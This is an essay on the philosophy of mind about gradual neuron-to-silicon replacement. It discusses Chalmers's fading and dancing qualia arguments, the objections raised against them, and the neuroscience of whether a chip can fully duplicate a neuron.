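Mogensen himself argues that it is indeterminate whether the subject is conscious in part of the series. He starts from a biological theory on which Dave's experience of the game is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O. The overall pattern of activity stays the same along the series, but the material changes. The activity is clearly brain activity in Dave and clearly not in Robot. For the cases in between, there may be no answer as to whether it is brain activity, because "brain" is vague, like "heap", and nothing settles how much of a brain has to consist of living cells.

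He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one imperceptible piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of Plato, and Aristotle's features never blur.

A series of ten cases can show how the answer works. Suppose Dave's neurons are sorted at random into nine equal batches, which are replaced one at a time. Case 1 is Dave, with nine living batches, and case 10 is Robot, with none. Suppose also that each reasonable definition of "brain activity" requires a minimum number of living batches, from three to seven. These numbers are invented, but any others would work the same way.

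Mogensen uses supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness in which a statement is true if it is true under every reasonable definition. If it is true under only some of them, it has a degree of truth, which here is the share of the five definitions that make it true.

| Case | Living batches | Definitions on which it has brain activity | Degree of truth of "it has Dave's vivid experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
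| 1 (Dave) | 9 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 (Joe) | 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 10 (Robot) | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Joe's 0.6 means that he has the whole of Dave's experience on three of the definitions and no experience at all on the other two. It doesn't mean that the uniforms look 60% as bright to him. He doesn't see pink on any of the definitions, so nothing has faded. Joe also isn't a conscious being who is wrong about what he sees, because the uniforms look to him just as he says on the first three definitions, and he isn't conscious on the other two.

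Experience doesn't vanish at any particular step either. The claim that case 4 has the experience and case 5 lacks it is true only if the minimum is six batches, so its degree of truth is 0.2. The corresponding claim for each of the other steps between case 3 and case 8 also has a degree of truth of 0.2. If billions of neurons were replaced one at a time instead of in nine batches, the degree of truth for each step would be tiny.

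Mogensen acknowledges that "experience vanishes at some step" is still true, because on every definition there is a step at which it vanishes, even though the claim isn't true of any particular step. Philosophers called epistemicists go further and hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't know, so for them there is a last conscious case.

Mogensen therefore argues that even a sudden end to experience needn't be absurd. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, until no sentence is left on the page. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow for as long as there is a sentence. Chips might likewise degrade whatever carries Dave's experience without changing what he experiences, until too little is left to carry any experience. Joe wouldn't notice the decay, because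 people who try to examine their experience of a blue sky mostly attend to the blue of the sky instead. The analogy makes a sudden end easier to understand, but no one knows whether experience behaves like pencil writing.

### The two assumptions

Mogensen's answer requires consciousness to have vague boundaries. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find this hard to accept, since it seems that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single-celled organisms to people in very small steps. It would be incredible if a single one of those steps had introduced experience, so unless everything is conscious or nothing is, there were probably borderline cases. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness has sharp boundaries comes close to assuming that the biological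 theory is false.

He also needs a form of holism about the brain. In the ten cases, neurons were replaced at random, but Ruth's surgeon began with her visual cortex. Suppose chips have replaced all her visual neurons and the rest of her brain is alive. On a biological theory, one might expect her to hear and smell as before but see nothing, while still saying that she can see. She would then be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience, so Chalmers's objection would apply again.

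Mogensen avoids this by assuming that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a pattern that binds activity across the brain into a whole. Ruth then sees and hears as she always did if the whole still counts as brain activity, and experiences nothing if it doesn't. In borderline cases, it is indeterminate whether she has any experiences. The assumption is compatible with people losing their sight through damage to the visual cortex, because the overall pattern in their brains no longer contains visual information, while Ruth's still does.

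One reason to believe in holism is that experiences are unified. Dave has a single experience of the game that includes both what he sees and what he hears, rather than two separate ones, and holism would explain why. Chalmers himself accepts holism about consciousness, with some caveats, so he isn't well placed to object. Other people reject it because they think, as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme does, that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity might not be available for a person to report, in which case a healthy person could have experiences they can't introspect. That would undermine Chalmers's argument in a different way. Mogensen allows that a critic might avoid this dilemma by rejecting holism for some other reason.

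### What this means for Ruth

In a working-paper version of his article, Mogensen (2024) said he had weakened the fading qualia argument but "certainly not refuted it". He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but kept changing his mind about holism. He concluded that we should be less confident that conscious AI systems are possible, but did not say how much less.

The argument should still lower Ruth's fear a little. Anyone who expects chips that exactly duplicate her neurons' function to end her experience has to accept one of three strange possibilities: a clear-headed woman could be completely wrong about what she sees, a single neuron could make the difference between having experience and having none, or there could be a time when it is indeterminate whether she experiences anything. But a half-silicon brain would be strange in any case, and we have no experience of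 people who have one. Observing such patients wouldn't help much if we had only their reports to go on. Chalmers also has a companion argument, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate. He used to consider it stronger than this one, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has changed his mind.

The remaining risk to Ruth depends on which critic is right. If Block is right, she could live for years with dim or missing experiences while sincerely telling her doctors that she feels fine. If the version of the biological theory that Mogensen describes is true, she would never go through that stage. The first few chips would leave her experience intact, and she could safely stop there, but nobody could tell her how many would be too many, and she would feel nothing once the replacement was complete.

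Schwitzgebel rejects the fading qualia argument but is fairly optimistic that beings made of other materials could be conscious. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that if the universe contains many intelligent species, it would be suspicious luck for ours to be one of the few that are conscious. This is some reason to think that consciousness doesn't require neurons, but not that coffee would taste the same to Ruth if her neurons were replaced with silicon.

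Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it covers only exact replacements. It wouldn't reassure Ruth about a chip that improves on the cells it replaces, or about an AI system that does her planning differently from her brain.

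## The dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, and Ruth stays conscious however many exact chips she gets, her experiences might change. A ripe apple might give her the kind of blue experience she used to have when she looked at the sky. She would still call it red and stop at red lights. Philosophers call this possibility inverted qualia, and Chalmers designed the dancing qualia argument to rule it out.

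The fading argument can't rule out inverted qualia, because it depends on Joe being wrong about his experience. Someone whose experience was halfway between red and blue might see purple, but she could see as many shades as before, and just as vividly. She would be right when she said that two shades differed or that a colour was intense. So Chalmers needed a case in which a person with inverted qualia would make a mistake, and he got one by making the change sudden.

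### The switch

Imagine eleven versions of Ruth looking at the same apple, with chips replacing 0%, 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of her brain. All are functional isomorphs, but the all-neuron version sees red and the all-silicon version sees blue. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one pair of neighbouring versions must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, suppose the first 10% makes the whole difference.

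The surgeon builds a silicon version of that 10% and installs it in Ruth's head as a backup, beside the neural circuit that does the same job. Both circuits receive the same signals from the rest of her brain, so they stay in corresponding states, but a switch lets only one at a time send signals back.

While the neural circuit is connected, the backup has no effect and Ruth sees red. When the surgeon flips the switch, Ruth becomes just like the version of her with 10% chips, apart from a disconnected piece of tissue, so the apple should look blue. If the surgeon keeps flipping the switch, red and blue "dance" before her eyes.

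Ruth notices nothing. The silicon circuit sends out the signals that the neural circuit would have sent, so the rest of her brain does what it would have done anyway. She doesn't flinch, lose her train of thought or say that something strange is going on. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ruth sees red when she looks at an apple, and her silicon isomorph sees blue. (This is the assumption to refute.)
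2. Somewhere between them are two isomorphs that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
3. With a backup circuit and a switch, a surgeon can turn one of these systems into the other, so flipping the switch makes a large change in a person's experience.
4. The flip leaves her functional organisation as it was, so she doesn't notice the change.
5. A rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in her own experience.
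6. So the assumption is false.

Chalmers treats premise 5 as a well-supported empirical claim that someone could deny without contradiction, but he warns against denying it. The molecules in a living brain change all the time while its cells go on doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, everyone's colour experiences might be changing back and forth right now, and our only reason to dismiss the idea is that we think we would notice. A defender of a biological theory could answer that experience depends on having living neurons, whichever molecules they contain at the moment. Chalmers thinks functional organisation is the only principled place to draw the line. That seems too quick, since a neuron remains a neuron when its proteins are renewed but not when a chip replaces it.

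He also imagines carrying out the experiment on himself, and predicts that he would report seeing a constant red and become even more convinced that organisation determines experience. But like the reports of Moravec's patient with her button, his report would not be evidence either way.

### Gaps in the set-up

The circuit can't be too big. Chalmers concedes that if it made up half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He thinks 20% or 25% might still be small enough, and that a much smaller circuit would probably be enough for the argument, since colour experience may depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex.

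The argument also allows a very slight shift, say from dark red to a slightly darker red, because nobody would expect Ruth to notice it. And it allows colours to change at the edge of her vision while she attends to something else, although they would presumably have to change back whenever she looked at them.

A more practical gap is that the argument doesn't rule out a change of speed altering experience. If the silicon circuit ran much faster than the tissue around it, the surgeon couldn't simply swap it in. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to invert colours when nothing else does, and he points out that one could still run the experiment on a slowed-down version of the circuit. But people like Moravec want to replace neurons partly because neurons are slow, so this gap may apply to the patients who most want the operation.

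*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* raises the quibble that adding a second circuit and a switch to Ruth's head changes her organisation, which might alter her experience if consciousness depends on the whole system. Chalmers would say that a circuit with no effect on the others is irrelevant to her organisation. He also suggests a version in which flipping the switch destroys the neural circuit, so that Ruth has no spare circuit afterwards. The switch then works only once, but the argument needs only one unnoticed change from red to blue.

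Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, suspects that Ruth might notice something after all. If brains are partly random, the states of the two circuits will diverge even though they receive the same input. He compares the circuits to two videos made by a partly random program. Each video looks fine, but one that alternates between their frames may look obviously wrong. The surgeon could prevent this by copying the state of one circuit into the other just before each flip. And if Ruth did notice a flicker, she would presumably notice the same flicker when the surgeon switched between two circuits made of neurons, so it wouldn't be evidence about silicon.

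### A change of experience and an experience of change

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) make the most direct attack on the argument. They agree that it would be very implausible for someone to experience dancing colours and report nothing, but they deny that Chalmers has described such a person.

Their patient is Bob, and the switch connects either his own visual cortex or a silicon duplicate. They call the whole system "CarboBob" when the original cortex is connected and "SiliBob" when the duplicate is. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue. When the surgeon flips the switch, SiliBob takes over from CarboBob, and SiliBob's experience differs from CarboBob's. That is a *change of experience*. It doesn't follow that either system has an *experience of change*, in which the apple seems to turn from red to blue. Chalmers needs an experience of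 change to get his absurd result, they argue, but his set-up gives him only a change of experience. The equivocation is that he moves from one to the other without an argument.

They think Chalmers's wording hides the gap. When he writes that "my experience will change", he assumes there is one person throughout. Elsewhere he describes the colours as dancing before "the system's inner eye", which suggests a viewer in the rest of the brain who receives colours from whichever cortex is connected. But the visual cortex is part of what does the seeing, and the rest of the brain can't see without it.

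They then argue that SiliBob could not experience the change, because he would have to remember how the apple looked before. They propose that people remember a sight by reactivating some of the mechanisms that produced it, including parts of the visual cortex. SiliBob's visual cortex is silicon, so he remembers the apple as blue and doesn't notice any change.

They support this with a more extreme case, in which each flip destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. A newly made SiliBob is physically just as he would be if CarboBob had never existed. Any experience of change would have to correspond to some physical state, and his physical state is the same in both cases, so CarboBob's last glimpse of red cannot make any difference to him.

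In *Responses to articles on my work*, Chalmers lists the paper among those he "may or may not respond to at some point", but his original argument suggests a reply. He could agree that Bob has no experience of change, since he says that the subject notices nothing. He finds it implausible that a person's experience could change so much without the person being able to notice. On this reading, he hasn't confused the two ideas, and the dispute is about premise 5. That premise might mean that people can notice the changes they experience *as* changes, or that they can notice any large change in their experience. Dancing qualia are a counterexample only to the second, broader claim, and ordinary life gives us little evidence for that claim. If someone's experience had ever changed and their memories had changed to match, nobody would have recorded it as an exception.

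Chalmers's reply also requires Bob to be one person throughout. Van Heuveln and colleagues refuse to say how many people there are, because philosophers don't agree on what makes someone the same person. If the surgeon switches only a tenth of Bob's brain, it seems natural to count one Bob. He is then wrong about how the apple looked a second ago, but not necessarily about how vivid or varied his colours are now. Joe, in the fading argument, makes a bigger mistake because he is wrong about what he is experiencing at that very moment.

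Chalmers first ranked this argument above the fading qualia argument because the change is so sudden and striking. By 2010 he had reversed the ranking. Mogensen doesn't explain why, though the difference between Bob's mistake and Joe's would be a good reason. Chalmers also used the argument against the possibility that silicon has no experience at all. In that version, the switch makes Ruth's colours alternate between vivid and tepid. Mogensen adds that this version doesn't threaten his own view, on which nobody's colours ever become tepid.

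### Nothing to notice it with

Schwitzgebel thinks premise 5 fails in this kind of case because, as with Joe, the part of the brain that introspects gets the same signal either way. He compares this to looking at a red tree 50 feet away through a device that turns all red light green. He would call the tree green, and nobody would conclude that his eyesight was bad.

Perhaps Ruth sees red simply because the introspecting part of her brain represents red, not because that part receives signals about colour from elsewhere. The surgeon could then change her experience only by switching that part between its two versions. Both versions would represent the apple in functionally the same way, so Schwitzgebel argues that she would have no concept or memory suited to registering the difference. Something similar may happen to everyone, as when a person sees a particular maroon, blinks, and doesn't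 notice that she now sees a slightly different maroon, because her colour memory isn't that precise.

He admits that the change in Ruth's case is much larger. She also misses it for a different reason. Her memory is too coarse to retain a shade of maroon, but it can easily tell red from blue. It fails here because it stores only an experience's effects, and the two experiences have the same effects. Whether that is absurd depends on whether human memory ever stores anything more.

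In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller makes the general idea easier to accept. He argues that we aren't justified in ruling out experiences we can't detect by introspection. Introspection, like eyesight, evolved to meet our ancestors' needs, so it would be surprising if it detected every experience. The cerebellum, for example, contains a large share of the brain's neurons and processes information about balance and the limbs. If it produced experiences, we probably wouldn't know, because it has few connections to the regions we introspect with. But nobody would ever have attended to those experiences, whereas Ruth is staring at the apple and thinking about its colour. Shiller's examples therefore give only limited support to the idea that she could miss the change.

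### Missed changes in ordinary vision

People often fail to see large changes right in front of them, which psychologists call change blindness. *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, 2000) reports that experiments have shown normal adults to be very bad at noticing changes to visible features of their surroundings. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes a case in which someone else replaces the person you are talking to during a brief interruption, and you carry on with the conversation. If you were experiencing the first person's face in detail, your experience changed a great deal and you missed it.

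People also misjudge how much they see. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, points out that vision seems equally rich out to the edges, although it is rich only in a small area at the centre. If you stare at a fixed point while a friend holds things up at the edge of your view, you will find it hard to name them or their colours.

These findings should make us less sure that a person would notice any large change in her experience. But many change blindness experiments work only because people are attending to something else, whereas Ruth is attending to the apple. The experiments also show that people miss changes in the *world*, which doesn't establish that their experience changed. If people experience only a few things at a time, someone who overlooks a new face may never have experienced the details that changed.

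As a reader called Pete commented on Schwitzgebel's post, the comparison is weakest on what a person could notice by trying. Someone who misses a change in a picture could have noticed it, and usually sees it at once when a friend points to the right spot. Ruth couldn't notice hers however hard she tried, even if someone pointed at the apple. Schwitzgebel replied that this is because Chalmers built the case to hide the change, much as a philosopher might imagine a brain in a vat that receives all the signals a normal brain would. People in ordinary life don't have switches in their heads, so how well they notice things is weak evidence of what Ruth would notice.

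### Surviving with different experiences

If silicon does alter experience, Ruth might come through all her operations conscious, still herself and in control of what she does, but experiencing different colours and tastes. She would tell her doctors that nothing had changed, and she would believe it. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, her memories would change too. She would remember her daughter's red coat in the colour she would once have called blue, so she would never miss the old colour.

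This seems much less bad than becoming a zombie. Someone who fears a hidden change for the worse, such as being in constant agony while sounding cheerful, can take some comfort from the fading argument. If Ruth's headaches became far more painful while she went on calling them mild, she would be as wrong about her present experience as Joe is. The fading argument gives no reason to rule out changes that preserve every contrast and intensity, such as a swap of red for blue.

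It is hard to say whether such a swap would harm her. She would have no regrets afterwards, but beforehand she might care a good deal about seeing her children's faces as she always has. If she only wants to keep having experiences, she doesn't need the dancing qualia argument. If she also wants coffee to taste the way it does now, the fading qualia argument isn't enough, and she has to rely on the dancing qualia argument, which Chalmers himself now considers weaker.

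## Whether a chip can do everything a neuron does

Chalmers's two arguments begin with a chip that does everything the old neuron did. If no such chip is possible, they don't apply to any operation Ruth could actually have. Several philosophers think the laws of nature rule out such a chip, because a neuron does much more than fire.

### Beyond firing

Programmers usually model a neuron as a switch that adds up its inputs and turns on if the total is high enough. In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Alfredo Parra (2025) quotes Stuart Hameroff, who calls this model a "cartoon neuron" and an insult to real neurons.

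The simplified picture of a neuron leaves out timing, among other things. In a thin fibre that carries pulses at one metre per second, each extra millimetre of length delays a pulse by a millisecond. Two pulses may make a cell fire if they arrive together but not if they arrive a few milliseconds apart.

A neuron's membrane also has tens of thousands of ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through. Pober and Schwitzgebel note that these respond differently to different chemicals, so the effect of an incoming pulse depends on what is in the surrounding fluid. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, explains that a single branch of a neuron can produce its own small spikes and release chemicals nearby while the rest of the cell stays quiet. A chip that copied only the pulses leaving the cell would miss this local activity.

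Some neurons influence each other without synapses. Gap junctions are tiny channels that let many kinds of molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. The brain's electric field also affects its neurons.

Astrocytes, which are glial cells rather than neurons, also help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviours, such as the startle response. Blood carries chemicals that change how neurons respond, and Cao and the neuroscientist Christopher Moore have proposed that blood flow helps to process information. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also acts as a signal between them.

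Much of what happens inside a neuron has no immediate effect on its firing. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, cites experiments in which neurons responded differently each time they received the same stimulus. He thinks this variation is more than noise, because the brain can use it to learn. Cao suggests counting a neuron's internal changes among its outputs, since they affect how it will respond later. A chip could therefore match a neuron's current firing exactly and still be a bad copy, if it doesn't later change as the neuron would have.

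### Nitric oxide

Nitric oxide is a gas that some neurons make in tiny amounts. Most chemicals that neurons release act on receptors on a cell's surface, but nitric oxide passes through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. It affects how synapses change with use, and blood vessels and glial cells also release it and take it up.

Suppose Ruth is learning a new neighbour's name. Cell A sends a burst of pulses to cell B across a synapse. Calcium flows into B and triggers an enzyme to make nitric oxide, a gas that spreads in all directions. Some of it drifts back to A, which then releases more signalling chemical the next time it fires. Some reaches cell C, which has no synapse with B, and changes how C responds to its inputs. Some relaxes the wall of a small blood vessel, which increases blood flow to the area.

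Suppose a surgeon had already replaced B with a chip that copies only its pulses. The chip detects A's signal and sends the correct pulses onwards, and at that moment nobody could tell the difference. But the chip makes no gas, so A's connection doesn't get stronger, C doesn't change, and the vessel doesn't widen as much. When Ruth meets the neighbour again that evening, A sends a weaker signal than it would have sent to the living cell. The chip still follows its rule, but its input is different, so its pulses are different too. One chip like this would hardly matter, but if there were millions, Ruth might not remember the name.

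Nitric oxide also doesn't fit the picture of a brain as a set of cells connected by wires. To a first approximation, its concentration c at any point changes according to

∂c/∂t = D∇²c − kc + q

where D determines how fast the gas spreads, k how fast it breaks down, and q how much the cells at that point are making. In the rule for exact chips, s_i(t+1) = f_i(s(t), x(t)), a cell's next state depends on the states of all the components. A designer who lists only the cells, and records only whether each one is firing, has left out c.

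Chalmers could reply that the designer should add each small patch of fluid to the list of components. That seems right, so nitric oxide is no counterexample to his principle that organisation determines experience. But it makes the surgeon's job much harder, because B's replacement would need a sensor for the gas, a supply of it, a way to release it at the right rate, and an internal model of everything the gas does inside a cell. Pober and Schwitzgebel suspect that only another living neuron could match a neuron's inputs and outputs that precisely.

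### Differences of degree

Godfrey-Smith says that the usual candidates for a perfect copy of Ruth wouldn't be perfect copies. He doesn't say that a perfect copy would lack experience because it was made of the wrong material. In his view, a robot can really perceive and learn, but it shares only the coarse features of these activities with a living animal. A brain changes a little with everything it does, whereas engineers design computers so that running them changes them as little as possible, except where the program requires it.

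In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) goes further and doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. He asks how closely its timing would have to match. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the difference is tiny but real. Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine everything a system is disposed to do, but behaviour can also be described more finely or more coarsely. If Ruth raises her arm a millimetre higher than she would have, it is unclear whether that counts as the same movement. So Godfrey-Smith thinks two systems can only be more or less similar in function, and that as chips accumulate, Ruth's brain and behaviour would both drift away from what they would have been.

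Cao makes a narrower claim, that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. Even though the brain's pinkish-grey colour plays no part in thinking, there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything the brain's actual materials do. She argues that a brain's functional isomorphs would have to be very like brains, but takes no position on whether they would share its experiences. She is more hopeful about copying a single, specific ability under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's features matter for that.

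Block has pointed out that gap junctions and slowly spreading chemicals may be impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. But he usually grants that the chips work and argues that experience might change anyway. In his article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* he distinguishes a *role*, the pattern of what causes what, from its *realizer*, the mechanism that carries it out. An abacus and a calculator can both add, but by different mechanisms. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that the mechanisms may matter to consciousness, though the materials may not, since neurons that used different ions might do just as well. If he had to give a number, he would give 50% each to the view that computation matters and the view that something beneath it does.

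Godfrey-Smith's main candidate is the way signals in the brain alternate between electrical pulses within cells and chemicals between them, though he calls this a speculation. The alternation would be gone from Ruth's head after the last operation in Chalmers's procedure, because the chips communicate with each other digitally. Godfrey-Smith offers a more ordinary explanation of why brains have it, which is that a purely electrical network might be fast but couldn't easily rewire itself through experience. He doesn't see why the alternation should explain experience itself.

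A blog post on Block's article, *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), objects that whatever physically fills a role also fills some finer-grained role. If the alternation matters because of what it does, then a system that did the same thing by other means should be conscious too. This brings Block closer to Godfrey-Smith, and the disagreement with Chalmers would largely be about how much detail a copy needs. Someone could avoid that conclusion by holding that even a perfect copy would feel nothing, as some theories imply.

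### Building a better chip

Commenting on Parra's post, Mitchell Porter accepts that an artificial neuron might have to represent many processes besides the pulse. He thinks this would require a finer-grained simulation but doesn't threaten the idea that the mind is a computation.

Parra thinks that "a little more" detail won't be enough. He compares a brain simulation to a computer model of flowing water, which can be very accurate without representing single atoms but can't predict what happens if someone heats the water to an extreme temperature or fires electrons through it. Similarly, engineers might test Ruth's chips on ordinary days and find no fault, then discover that they don't respond properly when she has a fever or takes a new medicine. One of Parra's own examples is xenon, an anaesthetic. Some isotopes of xenon are much less effective than others because their nuclei have a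 property called spin, and a designer who had modelled only the gas's chemistry would presumably miss this difference.

He is less convincing when he argues that nobody may leave out quantum mechanics, because it underlies everything in the brain. An electrician can ignore quantum mechanics when working on a staircase light, even though it underlies everything there too.

The computing power required is a more serious difficulty. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A computer might in principle be able to simulate a neuron molecule by molecule, but not quickly enough or in a small enough space to replace one inside a skull. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) draws on a similar limit, the unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information. A simulation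 of a whole uploaded brain could run slowly, but Ruth's chips have to keep up with the living cells around them.

Engineers might not need to copy everything a neuron does. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's case fails, largely because of how metabolism is divided into modules. If the modules are separable, engineers could copy the ones that affect signals and leave out those that only keep the cell alive. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. For example, a small reservoir of nitric oxide with a good valve might replace B's enzyme, at least in its effects on A and C.

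It might also be easier to replace a larger region in one go, including its glia and blood vessels. A program would then simulate nitric oxide inside the region, and only devices at its edge would need to handle real gas. If the gas travelled, say, a tenth of a millimetre before breaking down, about half the volume of a one-millimetre cube of tissue would be close enough to the surface to exchange gas with the cells outside, compared with only about 6% of a ten-millimetre cube. The surgeon could then enlarge the region cell by cell, moving the edge devices outwards.

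But the first step would remove tens of millions of neurons at once. Chalmers's argument that experience would not end suddenly relied partly on how little a single neuron matters, so it would be weaker for a step of that size.

### Noise and dying cells

Godfrey-Smith cites a passage in *The Conscious Mind* where Chalmers says that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating a person's abilities. A brain is noisy, so on any occasion it could have done any of a range of things, and a chip only has to stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that this may work for a single operation, but neurons keep changing through use, so small differences will compound.

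How much the errors compound depends on whether they are random or always in the same direction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each use of a synapse changes its strength by a random 1%, up or down. Because these changes partly cancel, the typical drift after n uses is about √n %. Suppose that a chip also adds an error of 0.1% per use, always in the same direction, for a total of 0.1n %. After 100 uses, both are 10%. After 2,500 uses, the random drift is about 50% and the chip's error is 250%. So a chip could make errors far smaller than the brain's own noise and still leave Ruth's brain in a state it wouldn't otherwise have reached. In practice, neurons adjust their sensitivity to keep their activity within limits, which might correct some of the chip's errors.

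People also stay lucid after losing many neurons. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, loses about a tenth of its neurons between the ages of 20 and 90. It would be strange if experience survived that loss but depended on every remaining cell being accurate to the millisecond. But this is more reassuring about Ruth's first chips than her last, because living neurons can compensate for scattered losses, and she would eventually have none left.

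Chalmers could also make a weaker version of the fading argument. He finds Joe implausible because Joe is clear-headed yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. A person can be clear-headed without matching anyone else's brain exactly. If Ruth still reasons and remembers well with half her neurons replaced, it would be almost as odd for her to be that wrong about her experience. The weaker version can't show that coffee would taste the same to her, and it gets weaker as she becomes less like her former self.

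### What implants have replaced so far

Engineers can copy a neuron's electrical behaviour very closely in the laboratory. In 2019, Alain Nogaret and colleagues at the University of Bath reported that their analogue chips responded to a wide range of injected currents in almost the same way as living neurons from the hippocampus and from the circuits that control breathing. But those chips don't make nitric oxide or grow new connections.

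Cochlear implants are the most successful neural devices in ordinary use. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into signals in the auditory nerve. For people who have lost these cells, a processor worn on the head splits sound into frequency bands and transmits the result through the skin to a row of electrodes in the inner ear. The electrodes, usually 12 to 22 of them, stimulate the nerve directly. Many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room, but music and noisy places remain difficult. Voices often sound robotic at first and become more natural over several months as the brain adjusts.

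Two dozen electrodes can therefore do a useful part of the work of thousands of cells. This is good evidence that the brain tolerates crude substitutes, but not that silicon can support experience, since the user's auditory cortex is still made of living neurons. Users also notice that their hearing has changed and tell people so, which Joe could not do.

The PRIMA implant, a chip two millimetres wide that sits under the retina, similarly takes over from dead light-sensing cells. A pair of glasses projects camera images onto it in infrared light. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025 that 26 of the 32 patients they tested after a year had a clinically meaningful improvement in visual acuity.

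Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and colleagues have tested a device deeper in the brain, in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events. The device records pulses in one part of the hippocampus, called CA3, uses a mathematical model to predict the pulses that should follow in the next part, CA1, and then stimulates CA1 in the predicted pattern. In 2011 they reported that this restored rats' performance on a memory task after a drug had disrupted the normal activity. In 2018 they reported that scores on picture-memory tests rose by 35% to 37% in a trial with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

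Their 2024 study used a simpler method, with one fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. This method changed performance in about a fifth of cases, improving it more often than worsening it. In 2025 Xiwei She, Song and colleagues described a model that could decode the category of picture from the timing of a patient's hippocampal pulses.

These devices stimulate a hippocampus that is still there. Even a complete artificial one might reveal little about whether chips can support experience, because people remain conscious without a hippocampus. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides. Molaison could hardly form lasting memories afterward, but he still held conversations and did crosswords.

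Most theories link experience to the cortex and its connections with the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Some implants do act on the cortex. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that stimulating the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years, through 96 electrodes, let her see spots of light and recognise some letters. But her own neurons produced what she saw. No one has yet made a chip take over the work of a patch of visual cortex, as happens in Ruth's first operation.

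### If the copy is inexact

If Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right that exact copies are impossible, the fading argument loses its second step, because no series of functional isomorphs leads from Dave to a silicon Robot. Organisational invariance might still be true, but it wouldn't apply to Ruth.

This would also give her some comfort, because only perfect chips guarantee that she would go on behaving normally if her experience disappeared. Godfrey-Smith expects the differences between living and artificial controllers to be visible from outside. He thinks the many changes inside her brain would alter both her behaviour and her experience, and that the change in behaviour wouldn't itself alter her experience. If so, a loss of experience would probably come with other faults, and her doctors could stop the replacement when her memory or moods began to go wrong.

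The warning would be hard to interpret, though. Ruth might answer questions a few milliseconds late but still feel everything she used to. She might forget names because her synapses no longer change properly, which would be a serious fault but wouldn't show that she had stopped feeling. Her engineers would also try to fix any faults the doctors found, perhaps by adjusting her chips to match recordings of her old brain until she remembered names again. The adjusted chips might still make no nitric oxide and produce the names in some other way, so her doctors would have lost one of their few warning signs.

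## Theories on which silicon would not be conscious

Suppose the engineers keep Ruth's behaviour normal, so that she still jokes and remembers names. Whether she still has experiences depends on what consciousness requires. Some theories require only the right pattern of information processing, which chips could supply. Others require something that a chip may lack, such as a metabolism or a particular kind of physical wiring. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat much of this as a disagreement about how detailed a description of a system must be to capture what matters for experience. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Ruth's implants and still disagree about whether she feels anything.

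### Simulating a mind

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. Searle imagines answering questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook written in English. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A program sorts symbols by their shape, and he thought shape alone could never give them meaning.

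Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the system would contain nothing but him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would then contain a second mind, which understands Chinese and can't tell him so. That sounds odd, but nobody expects a single neuron to understand English, and it isn't obvious why the man carrying out the rules should be a better judge of what the whole system understands than a neuron is.

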